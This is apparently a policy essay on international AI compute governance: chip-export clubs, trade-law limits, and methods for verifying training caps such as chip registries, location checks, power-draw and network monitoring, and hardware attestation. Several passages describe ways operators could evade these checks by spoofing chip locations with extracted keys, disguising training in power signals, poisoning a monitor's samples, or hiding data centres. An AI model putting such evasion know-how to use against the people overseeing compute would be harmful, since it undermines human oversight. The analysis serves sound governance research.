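In trade deals signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia promised to cooperate on controlling sensitive technology and to stop their companies from supplying buyers with items that American export controls deny them. The United States also signed non-binding technology deals with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea that autumn, which provide for cooperation between the countries' AI testing institutes. None of the American deals goes further on safety, and these do not oblige developers to report anything.

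Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, began with a declaration in December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the text, which opens by committing to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". The declaration does not require signatories to test models or report training runs, and does not promise them chips. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

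In November 2026, some of its members went a little further. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that nine governments had reached an accord to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. Singapore appears to have been the tenth to sign, since *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists it with the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

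The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration promise stronger protection for AI technologies that could give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage, according to 박's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026). They will set up five working groups but impose no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). American officials expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within about a week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still listed ten signatories and raised the question of how governments would finance and monitor their commitments, which include a proposed $250 million fund.

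The United Kingdom has proposed an agreement that would set safety rules but not share chips. In a speech published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham called for governments to keep humans in control of AI. He wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes China, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so the compact could reach countries that an American-led club would probably leave out. But Burnham has not announced a penalty for countries that refuse, and Britain may have to negotiate before it has a dedicated AI law.

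Three of the Compact's expected participants, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. They could connect the two by asking the United States to grant chip licences faster to countries that adopt the Compact's rules on incidents and independent checks. No government appears to have proposed this yet.

### Whether a club breaches most-favoured-nation duties

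A chip club would make exports easier only for countries with the required laws, which is hard to reconcile with the most-favoured-nation duty in Article I of the GATT. Belgium once had a similar arrangement. It charged a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family-allowance systems met its requirements. In 1952, a GATT panel found that the exemption conflicted with Article I because it discriminated between countries according to their domestic systems. An export rule that depended on a country's AI oversight would probably face the same objection.

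The club would therefore need an exception. The security exception suits controls meant to keep chips from a rival's armed forces, but it would be hard to use against Brazil only because it had too few AI inspectors. A club concerned with safety would have to rely more on the GATT's general exceptions, which include one for measures necessary to protect human life or health.

Trager and colleagues think the import and export controls they propose would probably qualify, because the risks are serious and controls based on internationally agreed standards would be easier to justify than controls based on one country's preferences. They add that the controls would have to be effective. Their legal analysis includes little about discrimination between countries, which is probably the greater difficulty.

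A WTO dispute over shrimp suggests how a club could deal with conflicts with trade law. The United States had banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the way the United States applied the ban, partly because it required essentially the same methods that American fishermen used and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries affected. In 2001, the Appellate Body accepted a revised version that allowed other methods if they were comparably effective.

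A chip club could follow this example by publishing its criteria, accepting different laws that achieve the same result, and giving every country a fair chance to qualify. It would still have to prove that its restrictions were "necessary". The United States did not have to, because the exception for conserving natural resources, which covered the turtles, has no such requirement. The club would probably lose a trade dispute if it supplied a friendly country with no AI regulator while refusing another country that had one.

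WTO members can also grant a waiver. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep diamonds from funding wars. This is a close precedent for a club that refuses to trade with outsiders. But a waiver needs the support of at least three-quarters of WTO members, and they usually decide by consensus, so China could probably block one for chips.

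### Mutual recognition and regional agreements

Mutual recognition is easier to justify. Article VII of the GATS lets a government accept another country's licences or certificates for service companies without accepting everyone's. But it must give other interested countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate similar terms or to show that their own certificates deserve recognition. The TBT Agreement encourages similar arrangements for testing goods.

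South Korea and the EU show how this might work for AI. The Korea Economic Institute of America reports that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places risk-management duties on systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. If South Korea and the EU agreed on what a developer's documents must contain, a Korean company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations could file one set in Seoul, and the European Commission could accept it. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU threshold but not the Korean one, so there might be no Korean filing for the Commission to recognise. The two sides would have to agree on a common threshold or leave the smaller models to the EU.

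Mutual recognition saves companies paperwork and gives governments a reason to make their rules more alike. It does not authorise a government to withhold chips from countries whose rules it rejects, and less paperwork is a much weaker incentive than access to chips. The legally safest arrangement would probably be to open recognition to any country with comparable oversight, and separately defend chip restrictions on military grounds under the security exception. But a country that improved its oversight would then have no assurance of getting chips, which removes the incentive that makes a club work.

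A regional trade agreement would not solve this problem either. The GATT lets members of a free-trade area favour one another if they remove barriers on substantially all the trade between them and do not raise new barriers against outsiders. The GATS similarly requires broad coverage of services. An agreement about chips alone would fail these tests. Members of a broad agreement such as the CPTPP could add a chapter on AI oversight, but the CPTPP includes neither the United States nor Taiwan. The regional exception would also be more useful for promising members quick licences than for justifying new bans on everyone else.

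### Objections from excluded countries

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the declaration's signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. The United States had already rejected this kind of charge when it launched Pax Silica. The State Department called the initiative "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY.

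The complaint would be harder to answer if there were a real club whose members had chips to withhold. Belfield expects some countries to see the Secure Chips Agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access. He replies that American controls already affect the whole world, so the agreement would at least give countries a known way to qualify.

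That is a good answer if the rules are clear and the suppliers follow them, but the history of nuclear trade gives some reason to doubt that they will. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, made an exception for India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States pushed for the exception because it wanted closer relations with India. The United States might also be reluctant to cut off a friendly government that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips but neglected AI oversight. If that government knew it would keep its chips, the penalty in the payoff example would be zero.

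Sovereignty is another concern. Fudan University's analysis argues that inspections under the withdrawn draft rule would have made data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia resemble American "enclaves", and that countries might have had to choose between digital sovereignty and advanced computing power. Trager and colleagues try to avoid this by leaving inspections of companies to national regulators. They also want countries without leading AI companies to have seats on the board, but would consider giving the most advanced countries more influence to persuade them to join.

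Poorer countries may also lack the money and staff to comply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an international body should help countries meet its standards, since this could widen their access to advanced AI. This help would matter more in a chip club than in an ordinary standards body, because a country that failed to qualify for lack of inspectors would also lose access to chips.

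A government that accepts a club's terms may still have to persuade the people who will live beside the data centres. The Philippines belongs to Pax Silica, but Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people there protested against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### The problem of China

If China stayed outside the club, it could keep developing frontier models under its own rules and eventually become the rival supplier in the payoff example. If it joined, it might use inspections and technical discussions to learn about American companies, as other members might learn about Chinese ones. Trager and colleagues note that the great powers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in regulating AI diverge more. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China,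 is more likely.

China might comply and still not get the chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying them but not sufficient, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. Better testing of commercial models would not remove American concern about China's military. China therefore has little reason to open its AI industry to inspection unless the United States makes a specific promise in return.

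One response is to start with a small club and add members later. Trager and colleagues argue that a small agreement may be the only one possible soon, and that it could encourage others to accept a broader one. This approach has worked for the FATF, but banks in most countries need access to dollars, while China is trying to end its dependence on American chips. Waiting to add members could therefore weaken the club's position.

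Governments could also agree on two sets of rules. A basic set, such as duties to report serious incidents, could apply worldwide without being tied to chip access, and allies could keep stricter rules among themselves. Trager and colleagues consider this compatible with their design, and the Manchester Compact could supply the basic set. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, so agreement on general principles is possible. Incident reports would be more useful than principles, but without a penalty for withholding information, each government could still decide how much to disclose.

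Access to markets might influence China more than access to chips. Chinese companies want to sell AI products abroad, and a European or Southeast Asian government could require evidence of safety testing before allowing sales. This leverage would not depend on the American lead in chips. The requirement would work best for cars, robots and paid services, and worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download and copy them without a customs check.

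Finally, the United States could offer China chips below the frontier in return for limited reporting. Its H200 policy already requires Chinese buyers to carry out identity checks as a condition of sale, and a negotiated version could also require notice of very large training runs. However, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited by Fudan University, warned that such sales could speed up China's military modernisation.

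## Verifying an international compute agreement without exposing secrets

Even with good reasons to join a compute agreement, rival countries would need a way to check on one another. The United States would not limit its training runs without evidence that China was doing the same. Neither country would admit inspectors who could copy model weights, read customers' data or learn about military work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove how a country uses its chips while revealing as little else as possible.

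According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that the work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing other large-scale work in known or hidden data centres.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^26 operations. At 34% utilisation, a developer could reach this cap with 38,000 H100s in 90 days or about 9,400 in a year. The leading AI companies probably train above this level already, so both countries would have strong reasons to cheat.

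*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, rates 20 methods of control by how ready they are. The table uses these ratings, except for network taps and whistleblowers, which the survey does not rate.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Remote location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
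| Power measurement | When and how much electricity the site uses | Ready for rough checks |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves | Designed but not built |
| Hardware attestation | Chosen facts about the work | Needs research |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared work is genuine | Needs research |
| On-site inspection | The number and layout of chips | Ready |
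| Whistleblowers | Whatever the person knows | Ready, but unreliable |

The survey concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often verify compliance without the missing technology.

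### Finding the chips

Because so few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Existing chips would be harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. The paper estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could perform 10^26 operations in less than four days.

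After registration, inspectors could check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. The operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot easily make it seem closer.

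This method locates the key rather than the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer could respond while the chip ran in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. However, the 2026 survey cites an estimate that the check would need only a few dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years.

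### Measuring power and network traffic

A power meter can provide clues about a data centre's work without access to its computers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then use less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use doesn't follow such a regular rhythm when the chips are serving users.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this signal in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each training step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a full day. Small test models trained with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach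 the same quality. Nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested real hardware by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single H200. Software was trained to recognize the current drawn by permitted work and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on 38,000 chips would raise about 4,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

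An operator could defeat this monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work. In one test, 18 five-second samples of training among 340 legitimate ones reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms to warn the inspectors.

Power readings are worse at measuring how much computing took place, because the energy needed for each operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on NVIDIA's older A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors using the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. One deliberate attempt to match the expected energy use hid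 at least 41%. When the operator was tightly restricted and inspectors could re-run the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

Running at peak speed for 90 days, 38,000 H100s could perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. If the same percentages applied to H100s, an operator who hid 41% of that would break the cap, while one who hid 5.9% could perform only 1.7 × 10^25 operations undetected. But at the largest known data centre, 5.9% of peak capacity could reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks, so power meters would need support from other methods at the largest sites.

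Network taps could provide some of that support. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Inspectors cannot reconstruct the data from it, but any later change to the data would produce a different hash. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors receive only the hashes.

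Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would repeat the work and report whether it matched the declaration. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, though it would not directly stop the training run.

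Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network that connects chips. Chips might work in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to exchange training updates. Inspectors would have to check only the cables and switches, so they would see none of the customers' work. However, developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this approach. The 2026 survey reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

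### Checking the declared work

A data centre could also prove compliance by accounting for its chip-hours. In a year, 38,000 H100s provide about 333 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 82 million at ordinary utilisation. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than three-quarters of the time, too few chip-hours would remain for a forbidden run. An agreement with a safety margin would require a higher share, because the operator might run the hidden work more efficiently.

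One way to confirm declared training is to repeat part of it. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records the training data used between copies. Inspectors choose two consecutive copies, and a separate computer repeats the training between them. If the result matches the second copy, the developer probably did the work it declared.

Inspectors who repeat a training run to check it will rarely get exactly the same numbers, because large clusters can add up rounded numbers in a different order each time. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, notes that forcing exact repetition can raise the cost or change the training process. Inspectors would therefore have to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide something within them. Cryptographic proofs could avoid repeating the work, but they still require too much computation for routine use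 on large models.

Repeating the computation on a separate computer also exposes the model to whoever controls that computer. Neither the United States nor China would send its best model weights to a computer in the other country. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". It would probably have to be on neutral ground, with both countries checking the hardware and guarding the building.

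Confidential computing might let chips do some of this verification themselves. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, and the chip checks its basic software when it starts. It can then sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it is running. With suitable software, a chip might attest that a job used 8 × 10^25 operations without revealing the code, data or weights.

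NVIDIA's H100 already has the basic features, but they are not ready for this purpose. According to the 2026 survey, the technology did not yet cover work spread over several chips. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin systems would extend protection to all 72 chips in a rack, but a training run on tens of thousands of chips would still span hundreds of racks. The survey cites an estimate that governance features in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

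Critics can also point to a long record of flaws. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. Because NVIDIA's system works with such processors, an attacker could make unprotected work on an NVIDIA chip look protected. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which cloud customers can reasonably expect their provider to prevent. Under a treaty, however, the main concern is that the machine's owner, who has physical access, will cheat.

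*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, because even a powerful government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one without leaving traces, and inspectors could take a few chips away for examination. The survey describes a flaw secretly built into a whole production run as a greater danger. Baker and colleagues propose combining separate kinds of evidence, so that a country would have to get past the chips and the external sensors and deceive its own staff, all at the same time.

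### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, seal doors and install cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would use such inspections as a fallback. If the inspecting body could not be sure what some chips were being used for, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. This would reveal nothing about the operator's work, but losing the use of the chips would be very expensive.

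Whistleblowers could reveal things that no sensor can detect, such as the existence of a secret site. As an example with invented numbers, if 50 people know about a forbidden training run and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With only ten people, the chance falls to 18%. A government could also choose people for their loyalty, which would make both figures too high.

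Existing whistleblower protections mostly cover people who report their employers. The European Commission opened a channel for reports about AI Act violations in November 2025, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Someone who exposes a government's secret programme is in much greater danger. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, was abducted by Israeli agents and spent 18 years in prison. A treaty would need to offer such people a safe way to report and probably somewhere to live afterwards.

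### Lessons from chemical and nuclear inspections

International inspectors already work in places with valuable secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country. The inspected country cannot refuse, but it can negotiate "managed access", which may allow it to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way. No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has not been tested in a real dispute.

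The convention's Confidentiality Annex limits inspectors to the information they need and requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A special commission can consider disputes over leaks. But under the annex, the organisation is not liable if its staff reveal secrets, which an AI company would find hard to accept. The EU, by contrast, can be liable for damage if Commission staff leak a developer's secrets.

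The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement lets a country keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them without taking copies. A later protocol, which most countries have accepted, lets inspectors into more places and allows managed access to protect commercial secrets. These arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared material.

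| Practice | Would it work in a data centre? |
|---|---|
| Choosing buildings at random | Yes, and also for choosing chips and periods of time |
| Covering equipment | Yes, since a rack reveals little from the outside |
| Testing only for banned substances | Yes, by asking only whether a run passed the cap |
| Keeping documents on site | Yes, for weights, code and customers' data |
| Secrecy agreements | Only partly, since nobody can recall copied weights |
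| Access after several days | Only with reliable records from before the visit |
| Exemptions for military use | Only if the exempt sites are small |

A country can wait up to 108 hours after a chemical inspection team arrives before letting it into the site. That delay would be a bigger problem for compute inspections because computers leave less evidence than chemicals. A factory would have trouble removing every trace of a nerve agent in that time, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the files soon afterwards. Inspectors would therefore need power readings or hashes that the operator could not change.

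Nuclear material is also easier to account for than AI models. A kilogram of uranium is in only one place at a time, and inspectors can weigh it without learning how to build a reactor. A model's weights can be in many places at once, and the most direct way to check a model is to run it. Counting chips is closer to nuclear accounting than checking models is.

Military work would need its own rule. The standard IAEA agreement lets a country remove nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. An AI agreement with an unlimited military exemption would be nearly useless, because the military could train the forbidden model. A small exemption might be tolerable. If each country could keep 5,000 H100s in closed military sites, those chips would need almost two years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors would still have to count the chips as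 they entered and make sure nobody added more.

Opponents could object that inspectors may be spies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Secrecy agreements would not have prevented this, because a government was doing the spying. It is safer to keep the secrets away from inspectors altogether, for example by giving them hashes instead of data. But even chip counts and power readings could reveal how fast a country was building its AI industry, which some governments would also consider a secret.

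### Chip location checks in the United States and China

The dispute over location checks is an early test of whether rivals can trust monitored chips. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify the location of advanced chips and prevent smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In the strictest version, a chip would have to signal its location when it came online.

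On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chip tracking and said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

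NVIDIA denied that its chips had any back doors that would let someone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that hackers would eventually find and exploit any such feature. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He accepted optional software that the chip's owner controls, such as performance monitoring tools.

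In December 2025, NVIDIA announced a tool of roughly this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in its audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts.

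The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. Its public position on smuggling has also changed. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was taking place.

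The bill was close to becoming law by early December. Newsroom America listed it in November as one of three chip bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three export-control bills and that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one, and the wording could still change.

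A location check is much less intrusive than a back door, since it can show roughly where a chip is without reading its data or switching it off. China still has some reason to be suspicious, because an American company designs the chip and its software, and the US government uses the results to enforce controls against Chinese companies. NVIDIA's distinction between optional and compulsory tools has also weakened now that some customers must use one.

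A treaty could make the same check more acceptable by letting both countries run the timing servers, examine the software and receive the same results. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that can both monitor and punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The simplest safeguard would be to leave out remote shutdown. Each country would still have to trust the other's chips, since the United States would need to monitor Chinese processors as well. External sensors partly avoid this problem because inspectors can supply their own.

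### Hidden sites and falling thresholds

These checks are of little use if a country can train a forbidden model at a secret site. *How to Catch a GPU* considers finding such sites the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

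The table shows how many H100s a hidden site would need to reach different training compute caps within a year, at 34% utilisation. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, and other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27.

| Cap in operations | H100s needed for a year | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 94,000 | High, and hard to conceal |
| 10^26 | 9,400 | Fairly good, unless someone conceals it |
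| 10^25 | 940 | Low from outside |
| 10^24 | 94 | Very low from outside |

A cap of 10^26 is therefore close to the limit of what satellites can reliably enforce. A determined government could probably evade detection more easily than the table suggests by putting chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

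Hidden data centres are arguably a problem mainly at the start of an agreement. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a secret site can use only chips made before the agreement, which will gradually fail or become outdated. A factory for advanced chips would be much harder to hide than a data centre. This argument depends on chipmaking staying concentrated in a few places, and it is weaker for a model that a country could train in the agreement's first year.

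Better algorithms make verification harder over time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent the same capabilities, and within a few years they would have to look for sites the size of a shipping container.

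Supporters can answer that even a few years of reliable limits would give governments time to develop better safety measures and inspection methods. Countries could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though such restrictions would be harder to verify than limits on chips and would affect far more people. A lower cap would also affect more people. The 2025 draft treaty would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which would bring inspectors into many universities and small companies that have no plans to build a dangerous model.
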